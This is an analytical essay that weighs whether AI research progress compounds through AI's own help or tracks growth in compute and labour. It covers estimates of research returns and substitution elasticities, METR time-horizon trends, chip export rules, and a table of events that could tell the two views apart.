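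The slope is about as uncertain as the starting point, because both ends of the line are educated guesses. A reader of the grading pointed out that individual estimates of AI's speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 30% to 700%. The AI Futures Project replied that it wished it had better estimates and that its grade for uplift was "arguably" too harsh.

Kokotajlo and Second Thoughts also interpreted revenue differently. Kokotajlo considered the AI companies' rapidly growing sales good evidence that their products were useful in the real world. Second Thoughts described the sales as extraordinary for such a young technology, but low for models as capable as the benchmark scores implied. Revenue could grow like this whether or not AI progress is accelerating itself, so agreeing on how to interpret it would not have settled much.

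### What the later forecasts add

The forecasters became more cautious when progress fell behind the scenario, but only briefly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

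In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall grade from 65% to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. The two grades are not directly comparable, because the update dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and started grading AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. That effect still lagged far behind most of the other measures, again partly because of the lower starting estimate.

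The August update also contains a forecast that opponents could use. It assumes that the extra coding speed from AI, meaning the speed multiple minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that the automated coder will arrive when programmers are 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival at about May 2028. Programmers should be about five times as fast by June 2027.

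That number has a date attached, so a sceptic could dispute it with another number. But the doubling time is shaky because it rests partly on two surveys of Anthropic staff, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. The earlier figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, while the later one is a different kind of average. Adjusting for an unusually strong new model gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which Kokotajlo lengthened to five, partly out of respect for colleagues' judgement. Using 3.5 months would bring the automated coder forward to about November 2027.

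Even a correct forecast of coding speed would be only a partial test, because if compute is a bottleneck, programmers could become five times as fast while AI research sped up much less. Lifland and Kokotajlo made the same point in February, when a survey at Anthropic suggested that AI had doubled coding speed. Someone who holds the input-driven view could therefore accept the entire coding forecast and still deny that progress compounds. To tell the two views apart, each side would also have to forecast how much faster software progress becomes at each level of coding speed.

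Forecasters can disagree even when they share evidence and a model. One reader of the AI Futures Project asked why Lifland and Kokotajlo still published different forecasts, and whether they were failing to persuade each other. In August, Kokotajlo adopted the model's result almost unchanged, while Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages.

The forecasters have also decided that from now on their forecasts will apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes sense, since they want governments to slow it down. But if there is no automated coder by the forecast date, they and their critics will have to agree on whether anyone slowed development before they can judge the forecast.

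## Why can faster progress fail to tell the two views apart?

Over the past few years, AI companies have hired more researchers, bought more chips and given more of their work to AI. Because these inputs rose together, we can't tell from a steeper capability curve which of them caused it. Economists call this an identification problem. More data of the same kind would not solve it, because each explanation would fit the new data equally well.

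Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory quadruples both its experimental compute and its research labour (people and AI together), and its pace of software progress doubles. On the input-driven view, the pace could rise with the square root of compute, with extra labour adding nothing. On the self-acceleration view, it could rise with the square root of labour. Both formulas predict the doubling, and their predictions differ only when the two inputs grow by different factors. If labour quadruples again while compute stays the same, the compute formula predicts no change and the labour formula predicts another doubling.

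AI labour makes the inputs even harder to separate, because companies need chips to run it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate how many AI researchers a company can run by multiplying its software quality by the computing power it gives them, then dividing by the computing power each one needs. A company that triples that computing power gets three times as many AI researchers without improving its software. So even if AI causes most of an acceleration, the acceleration could still come from the company buying more chips.

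### Estimating r from past growth

Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI tried to estimate the returns to research, r, from growth since late 2022. They divide the growth of software by a weighted average of the growth in compute and staff, using figures from OpenAI for both inputs:

r = software growth / (compute weight × compute growth + labour weight × staff growth)

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

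These are continuous yearly rates, so a rate of 1.1 means that the computing power needed for a given result fell each year to about a third of what it had been the year before. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute gets a weight of 0.67 because that is roughly its share of the company's research spending.

An r of 0.96 is just below the threshold of 1, but it describes years when compute was growing quickly. If compute stops growing, labour is the only input growing, and it has only a third of the weight. The effective r then falls to about 0.32, which is too low for progress to compound.

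Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by the number of published papers. The central estimates were then above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, with the highest for language models. But the 90% intervals are very wide, and the estimates as a whole fall on both sides of 1. Dividing them by three to allow for fixed compute puts all the central estimates below 1.

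Other plausible inputs give very different answers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that AI researchers would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute. Since 10 to the power 0.4 is about 2.5, this implies weights of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour. He also estimated that compute was growing fourfold a year, labour 1.6-fold (after a discount for people working in parallel) and software three- to fourfold. If software grows 3.5-fold a year, the same formula gives an effective r of 0.90 when compute is fixed.

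Greenblatt later accepted that each doubling of software efficiency might be worth two doublings of AI labour, because better software makes AI workers more capable as well as more numerous. That would double the effective r to 1.8.

Ho also revised the software figure in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), which puts software progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The table shows how these choices change the result.

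| Assumptions | r while compute grows | Effective r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's original figures | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Same, but software improves 2-fold a year | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Same, but software improves 10-fold a year | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Same, but software improves 50-fold a year | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Greenblatt's figures | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Greenblatt's figures, counting more capable AI workers | 3.0 | 1.8 |

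The assumptions in every row are reasonable, yet the results range from a loop that fades quickly to one that compounds strongly. Ho and Whitfill also think the compute weight could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.75, which hardly changes their r but moves the effective value between 0.40 and 0.23.

### What the estimates leave out

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their figures for OpenAI ignore ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, a design used in language models and inspired by work in computer vision. Academic labour and compute probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's. Including them would mean that the same software progress took less growth in research input, so the true r would be higher.

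Leaving out AI labour has the opposite effect. If AI assistance had made research labour grow at a rate of 1.5 instead of 0.85, the first calculation would give an r of about 0.80. The omission probably matters little for 2023, when AI could do hardly any research, but it would matter a great deal for 2026.

The calculation also assumes that software improved at a constant rate, because the only available figure is an average for the whole period. It is therefore poorly suited to testing whether progress is accelerating. Ho and Whitfill suspect that software progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

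Their model comes from the study of whole economies, where research input and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an AI company might increase its research labour by several orders of magnitude within a few years. The model puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite number of them could make infinite progress in five minutes. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

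A deeper problem with the software figure is that some of what researchers measure as software progress comes from larger training runs. Ho describes experiments comparing the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. At the smaller of two training scales, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result. At the larger scale, with 30 times as much compute, it needed 26 times less. Extrapolating to the scale of recent models gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the transformer and one later change in how developers balance model size against data.

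On this account, a company that trains bigger models each year will appear to be making rapid software progress even if nobody has a new idea. Someone who holds the input-driven view could therefore attribute part of the 1.1 to compute instead of software, which would lower r. But the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains that improvement more easily.

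Better data could support either view. Companies bought much of it, so it is another input, but AI systems can also filter data and build training exercises. Ho now considers a software-only explosion less likely, though still possible.

### Can labour replace missing compute?

Reducing r to a third depends on an assumption about how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When compute is fixed, extra labour can keep research growing if the elasticity is above 1, but research output eventually reaches a ceiling if it is below 1. At 0, extra labour achieves nothing without extra compute. Ho and Whitfill's calculation uses an elasticity of exactly 1.

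Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The size of that shift gave an estimate of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily.

They then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

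Neither estimate is reliable. The estimates rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. It also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the second regression, so the very close fit to the data is little evidence that the estimate is right.

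The choice matters because, as Whitfill and Wu show, the conditions for a software explosion depend on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If the elasticity is below 1, new ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion.

An elasticity below 1 still allows a large speed-up before progress reaches the ceiling. Forethought calculated a 30-fold limit, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83. The next table uses the same formula to show the pace of software progress as a multiple of the starting pace, with compute fixed and with labour and compute equally important at the start. The table leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

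| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, close to Whitfill and Wu's estimate for large experiments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71, typical of US manufacturing | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83, Forethought's example | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

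With ten times the labour, every elasticity except 0 gives a pace between 2.4 and 4.6 times the original. We could hardly distinguish these paces with current measurements of AI progress. With a thousand times the labour, the range is about 5 to 330 times the original. So the early part of a compounding acceleration could look almost the same as a modest one-time speed-up, even to someone who knew exactly how much labour had grown.

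The history of AI is some evidence against a low ceiling. By one rough estimate, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and labour by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should by now be a severe bottleneck and extra chips nearly useless, but companies keep buying chips. People who expect a compute bottleneck can reply that chips also became far cheaper, and that the number of near-frontier experiments has probably changed little because the largest models grew so quickly.

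Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. If so, limited compute would be unlikely to stop an acceleration early on but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude. Measuring the elasticity properly would require experiments, such as randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets.

### Capability indices

AI progress can evidently speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from 37 benchmarks, began rising faster in early 2024. AI assistance probably did not cause that change, since even at the end of the year it was doubtful whether AI contributed much to research.

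A new debate began in 2026 after Anthropic released Claude Mythos. On the company's version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations. The result might be a fluke, with Anthropic catching up after lagging behind. The company might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which would fit a price about five times higher. The model might have learned general skills that help with all kinds of long tasks. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast.

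Todd thought the first two were most plausible, partly because Mythos was a single data point and appeared to be on trend when converted to Epoch AI's scale. But one reader pointed out that the conversion used Anthropic's own data, so it was not an independent check.

Stronger evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a year of models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This weakens the case that the speedup was a fluke. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which counts against Todd's other favoured explanation.

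Someone who holds the input-driven view could still dispute this evidence on several grounds. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities. If so, part of the jump was Anthropic's scores catching up with its models' abilities. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration is tentative. Training compute is also only one input, and a company could have sped up progress by moving chips to experiments, hiring well or buying better data.

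Outsiders can't check most of these possibilities because of Anthropic's redactions. Even people who saw the redacted evidence were unsure, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but then said the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

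How long faster progress lasts would help show whether extra inputs explain it. In Ho and Whitfill's model, a one-time build-up that raised experimental compute to about 2.8 times its usual trend could temporarily double the pace of software progress, assuming extra research effort raises the pace in proportion. Keeping the pace doubled through compute alone would require compute to grow about 20-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold. If the faster pace lasted for several years without anything close to that growth, compute would be a poor explanation.

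A lasting speed-up could still be a one-time gain from AI. If so, and if the other inputs stay on trend, next year's figure should also be about 1.9. If AI's help multiplied the pace by the same amount again, the figure would be about 3.6. Results currently vary enough between ways of analysing the benchmarks to obscure even that difference.

Two people who prefer different mixes of benchmarks could also see different trends in the same models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's index, at 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable scored 167. The two sides would do better to agree on a mix before the next models appear.

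### Time horizons

METR's other widely quoted measure, the time horizon, has also risen faster. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. On a revised version of the test, released in early 2026, the doubling time was about four months from 2024 onwards.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes how quickly even recent forecasts became outdated. Claude Opus 4.5 could manage tasks of about five hours, and the older trend implied that models would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Todd reports that Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, reached 14 hours.

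*METR time horizons now 10x year* suggests that horizons grew faster because companies greatly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning, starting from a small share of their budgets. If that share rises from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets 50 times as much compute even if the total budget stays the same, but companies can't repeat that increase. The article therefore predicts that horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If they are still doubling every four months well after reinforcement learning's share of compute has levelled off, this explanation will have failed.

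Progress has not clearly slowed so far. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes newer results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But a one-time speed-up would also produce a change from seven-month to four-month doublings, followed by steady growth at the new rate.

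Part of any apparent acceleration could come from how the test measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. An AI system improving at a constant rate would appear to speed up as it crossed the easier range. This can't explain the rise from five hours to 14 hours, because tasks of that length are well above that range.

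Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than they affect individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while plausible errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

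The test was also running out of hard tasks just as the argument became more important. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Todd had expected Mythos to reach about 40 hours, longer than any task in the set.

Horizons could even grow faster than exponentially without any change in the speed of research. Todd argues that an AI system that learns to plan and correct its own mistakes might progress quickly from tasks that take weeks to tasks that take months, because both need the same skills. One of his readers doubted this, noting that a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks may still be unable to direct a large project for years. But if Todd is right, an accelerating curve would be evidence of what the model had learned, and someone who holds the input-driven view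 could accept that the curve was accelerating without changing their mind.

The November update also tested work closer to research. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Progress on such tasks would answer the objection that the trend covers only work with checkable answers, but it would not show what caused the progress.

### Productivity, revenue and the price of chips

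Staff surveys measure AI's contribution more directly, but converting their results into a pace of progress requires the disputed weights. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Four times the labour would make software progress about 1.6 times as fast under Ho and Whitfill's weights and 2.3 times as fast under Greenblatt's. METR's estimate of a doubled pace falls between the two, so it fits either set of weights.

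Greenblatt thought the true gain in labour productivity was closer to 1.6-fold than 4-fold. Todd estimated that a gain of that size would speed up AI progress only about 1.2-fold. Supporters of the input-driven view can also point to earlier studies in which programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. Timed trials of the same work with and without AI would resolve that objection, but not the one about weights.

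Revenue growth can also appear to accelerate because the mix of companies changes. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the average growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

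Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it each year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold each year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Each company's growth rate would show whether this explains the trend. Even if it doesn't, sales growth could speed up without research speeding up.

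The price of computing power had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. Todd suggests that prices might rise if software were improving faster than the supply of chips was growing, because each chip could do more valuable work. Someone who holds the input-driven view could instead attribute the rise to customers using more AI, and could argue that expensive chips make a compute bottleneck more likely. To separate these explanations, an observer would need to know whether companies were bidding for chips to serve customers or to run experiments, and how much software progress the additional experiments produced.

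## Which events in the world would tell the two views apart?

Chips, staff and AI assistance have mostly grown together, so the most useful events are those in which they stop doing so. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a 2026 post by a participant in Redwood Research's futurism writing programme, lists such events and grades most of them as strong, medium or weak evidence. In a software-only takeoff, AI improves AI software at an increasing speed until it reaches superintelligence. The self-acceleration view doesn't require progress to get that far, only to compound, but both depend on r.

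### When computing power stops growing

The two views differ most clearly about what would happen if companies kept hiring researchers and improving their models but could not get more computing power. According to the takeoff post, if progress kept accelerating after chip supply neared its limits, this would be strong evidence that labour was responsible for much of it.

On the input-driven view, software progress should slow noticeably if compute stops growing. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, compute accounts for about three quarters of the growth in research input. Suppose compute stays flat while staff numbers keep rising at the same rate and AI adds no labour. If the pace of progress rises in proportion to research effort, their model implies that software progress would slow from threefold a year to about 1.9-fold a year after twelve months, and to 1.6-fold a year after two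 years.

A one-time speed-up from AI would not prevent this slowdown. Suppose AI had just doubled the pace, so that software improved ninefold a year (two threefold gains) instead of threefold. Researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner, and after twelve months without extra compute the pace would fall to about 2.2-fold a year.

If progress compounds, the pace should rise instead, though perhaps slowly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With an r of 1.2, each doubling of research input takes about 13% less time than the last, so the doubling time halves after about five doublings. Observers might not be able to measure such a gradual acceleration within a year. But even a steady pace would be surprising on the input-driven view, because something would have to replace the missing growth in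 compute.

This event would distinguish compounding progress from both of the other hypotheses. The main difficulty is knowing when experimental compute has stopped growing, because companies could stockpile chips before a shortage or divert them from customers to experiments. A company that uses a third of its chips for experiments could triple its experimental compute by using all of them, equal to about ten months of growth at OpenAI's recent rate.

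Chips could also keep improving after factories reach capacity. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research input into computing hardware has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Opponents should therefore track the computing power used for experiments rather than the number of chips.

Some observers expect growth in computing power to slow from about 2028. New chip factories take years to build, so a shortage could last long enough to be a useful test. Two years of results would be available in about 2030, which is also when the takeoff post predicts "reasonably decisive evidence".

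### Laboratories with little computing power

Some researchers already have far fewer chips than their rivals, so we can see how researchers cope with a shortage without waiting for a worldwide one. If compute is a bottleneck, they should fall behind or depend on ideas from laboratories with more chips, whereas if labour can replace compute, they should keep making important discoveries.

The takeoff post says it would be medium-strength evidence if companies continued to make up for a shortage of compute with talent, as it says Anthropic has done in recent years. The post says it would be strong evidence if groups with very little compute, such as university researchers with a few chips or Chinese laboratories under effective export restrictions, continued to make large contributions to AI algorithms.

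The second version is better because a laboratory can keep up by copying. If it reproduces each advance six months later, it will stay six months behind the leader whether or not labour can replace compute. An original method that richer companies adopt would be stronger evidence that labour can, although outsiders may not know whether those companies had already discovered it in secret.

The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model approached the performance of leading US systems even though Moonshot had comparatively limited computing resources, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026). This looks like evidence against a compute bottleneck, but there are several other explanations.

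A company that distils a rival's model, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one, benefits from experiments that the rival paid for. The company's own compute is therefore a poor guide to what the research required. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Egypt Independent reported that Moonshot's head of enterprise business denied it.

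Moonshot may also have had more computing power than outsiders thought. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that Kratsios suggested Moonshot had got around US export controls on Nvidia chips, and that the Commerce Department was investigating. Or K3's scores may overstate its abilities, since many developers of open models have tuned their models to do well on benchmarks.

Some explanations of K3's success do favour labour. One analyst told DW that much of it came from talent, infrastructure and resources, and another said US chip controls had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient". But we can't tell from K3's performance alone how much each factor contributed.

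### A live test: the US rule on remote access to chips

A new US rule may provide better evidence, because it cuts some laboratories' access to chips for reasons unrelated to their research progress. Chinese companies had been avoiding import restrictions by renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, 2026).

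Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the normal six months or so to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would delay its next major model, Kimi K4, from about January 2027 to the middle of that year.

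If the gap does double, that would do little to support the input-driven view, because people on the other side would expect much the same. With half the chips, training a model of a given size takes about twice as long, however good the researchers are. Chen (2026) also reported, in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, that Moonshot planned to make K4 much larger than K3, so the gap might have grown without the rule. And AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company that loses chips also loses some of its research labour.

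US companies have also been getting better at preventing distillation, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the chip rule. The Chinese company Z.AI delayed its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned to release in November, and one of The Business Times' sources attributed part of the delay to these safeguards. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), researchers at DeepSeek estimated that losing access to distillation entirely would put them nine months behind the leading US models, up from three to six. If Moonshot falls behind, the cause could be reduced access to distillation, with the chip rule contributing little.

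If Kimi K4 arrives in January and performs well, that won't show that Moonshot can manage without the chips, because the company could have finished K4 using its existing arrangements. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The model after K4 will be the first developed entirely under the rule.

Later results could also mislead if the rule turns out to be weak. The United States might grant licences or revise the rule after public comments close on 19 January 2027, and Chinese companies might find other sources of chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that US sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China also increase the computing power available there. But Moonshot has reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre,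 which suggests the restrictions are having some effect.

Release dates are therefore a poor measure. It would be more useful to know how much computing power Moonshot needs to reach a fixed test score, and how quickly that amount is falling. Observers would also need to know how much experimental compute the company lost. For example, if its software progress slowed to half its previous pace, that would fit a 65% loss with Ho and Whitfill's weights and an 82% loss with Greenblatt's.

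Comparing several Chinese laboratories could help with the distillation problem. If they all faced the same safeguards against distillation, and those that depended heavily on overseas chips slowed down more than the others, the difference would probably be due to chips. There are only a few such laboratories, though, and they differ in many other ways.

If Moonshot kept improving its software at the same pace with far less compute, that would weaken the common objection that a compute bottleneck would prevent self-acceleration. But r could still be below 1 because ideas were getting harder to find, and then AI's help would produce only a one-time speed-up.

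### Small experiments that work at full scale

A compute bottleneck is less likely if researchers can discover good methods in small experiments and apply them to the largest models. According to the takeoff post, this would be strong evidence that experiments need little compute. In one of the post's examples, an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, might work as well in large projects as in the small ones where people developed it. In the other, researchers might be able to improve the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning without much compute.

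People who expect a bottleneck predict that many promising methods will stop working at full scale, and that small experiments will miss some of the best ones. The transformer provides some evidence for each side. In the experiments Ho described, it beat the older design at both scales, but by much more at the larger. A small experiment would have identified the better design but greatly underestimated its value.

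Famous successes are a biased sample, because few people hear about methods that worked only in small tests. The two sides could avoid this bias by choosing ten methods before anyone tries them at full scale. Suppose proponents expect 60% of the methods to keep most of their advantage at that scale and sceptics expect 30%. If six do, the likelihood ratio is about 6.8 in the proponents' favour. If only three do, it is about 6.3 in the sceptics' favour. These figures assume that the ten results are independent, which is unlikely if several methods rely on the same trick.

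The first results could come within a year or so, once developers publish enough about how they trained a new model. As with Moonshot, the results would be about the compute bottleneck, so they would change someone's view of self-acceleration only as far as their doubts were about compute. Mathematical or conceptual work that improves AI would be weaker evidence, since AI systems might need enormous amounts of computing power to produce it.

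### Very large gains within weeks

A sudden fall in the computing power needed for top performance would be more dramatic. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2023 about an extreme case, a 100-fold efficiency gain in one month, but a smaller gain would still be remarkable. Even at Epoch AI's recent estimate of tenfold progress a year, software should become only about 1.3 times as efficient in six weeks. A tenfold gain in those six weeks would equal a full year's progress at that rate.

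One such gain would not show that progress compounds, because it could come from a single idea or from a company releasing months of improvements at once. Distillation can also make a small model look very efficient if nobody counts the compute used to train the larger model it was trained from.

A second gain of the same size, in less time than the first, would be much harder to explain as a one-time speed-up. Both gains would have to apply to a broad range of abilities, and measurements of them would have to count the resources used for any teacher model. Forethought notes that adjusting a model after its main training is much quicker than training a new one, so the earliest gains to occur within weeks would probably come from such adjustments or from small test models.

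The two sides would also have to agree on how long the acceleration must last. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows down after about a thousandfold improvement. Progress would have compounded only up to that point, so someone who had predicted compounding would be right even though software alone might not have led to superintelligence.

Nobody knows when such gains might occur. They are unlikely on either view until AI does most of the research, so their absence over the next year would be weak evidence for either view.

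### Whether ideas get harder to find

Even without a compute bottleneck, progress could slow because ideas get harder to find. Both views allow for this, but on the input-driven view the difficulty rises fast enough to keep r below 1.

According to the takeoff post, evidence on this will probably be relatively weak, because today's rate of discovery is a poor guide to how hard it will be to find ideas that nobody has looked for yet. One sign the post suggests is a constant interval between major breakthroughs, with, for example, a discovery in 2027 comparable to the transformer or GPT-3. But people may not recognise a breakthrough until years later, and a few breakthroughs aren't enough to establish a trend.

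Breakthroughs could also be getting harder even if they come at constant intervals. If research labour doubles every year and a breakthrough comes every five years, each one takes 32 times as much labour as the last. So we need to know how much labour each breakthrough takes, as the post acknowledges by calling for studies that control for labour. Existing estimates of r are too uncertain to tell us.

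Another approach is to estimate how much room for improvement is left. Forethought estimates that the first AI as capable as top human experts might need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person needs to learn. If so, the brain uses a much more efficient learning method. But knowing that such a method exists doesn't tell us much about how hard it is to find. Neuroscientists could strengthen the argument by working out how the brain learns, for example how it connects a success to a decision made long before.

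### How the events compare

The table compares six versions of these events, all with invented probabilities. Each grade is the one the takeoff post gives to the most similar evidence. For someone who starts with even odds between a one-time speed-up and compounding progress, the last two columns show how likely they would then think compounding is.

| Event | Grade | Chance if AI adds little | Chance if one-time speed-up | Chance if compounding | Compounding, if it happens | Compounding, if it does not |
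|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress keeps its pace or speeds up for two years after experimental compute levels off | Strong | 3% | 8% | 65% | 89% | 28% |
| By 2028, leading companies adopt a major method from a laboratory with a tenth of their compute | Strong | 55% | 55% | 70% | 56% | 40% |
| At least half of ten methods, chosen in advance, keep most of their advantage at full scale | Strong | 30% | 30% | 60% | 67% | 36% |
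| By 2029, two tenfold efficiency gains occur within six weeks each, the second faster | None | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 95% | 47% |
| By 2029, doubling research effort still yields as much software progress as in 2026 | Weak | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Kimi K4 arrives at least a year after K3 | None | 60% | 60% | 55% | 48% | 53% |

The levelling-off of compute is the best test because either result would change someone's mind. The two tenfold gains would be even more convincing, but they would probably not happen even if progress compounds. Moonshot's release date is the easiest to observe but is almost useless as a test.

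Someone could reasonably choose different numbers, especially for the second and third events. In the post, those events count as strong evidence on whether experiments need much compute, which is only one of the conditions for compounding. Someone whose only doubt was the compute bottleneck would give them much more weight.

Other events that attract attention would be less informative. The takeoff post rates large productivity gains from automated coding as a weaker signal, because it predicts that after full automation, progress will be limited mainly by AI's judgement about which research to pursue. Faster growth at young technology companies would also be ambiguous, since a strong economy could cause it.

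*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. That would be a good reason to reconsider how much AI can do, but a laboratory could automate half of its research and get only a one-time speed-up. The paper also recommends combining several imperfect signals instead of relying on one, which suits these events because they have different weaknesses. For example, distillation can help a laboratory keep up with its rivals but doesn't help a new optimiser work at full scale.

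### Can early evidence reveal what later AI will do?

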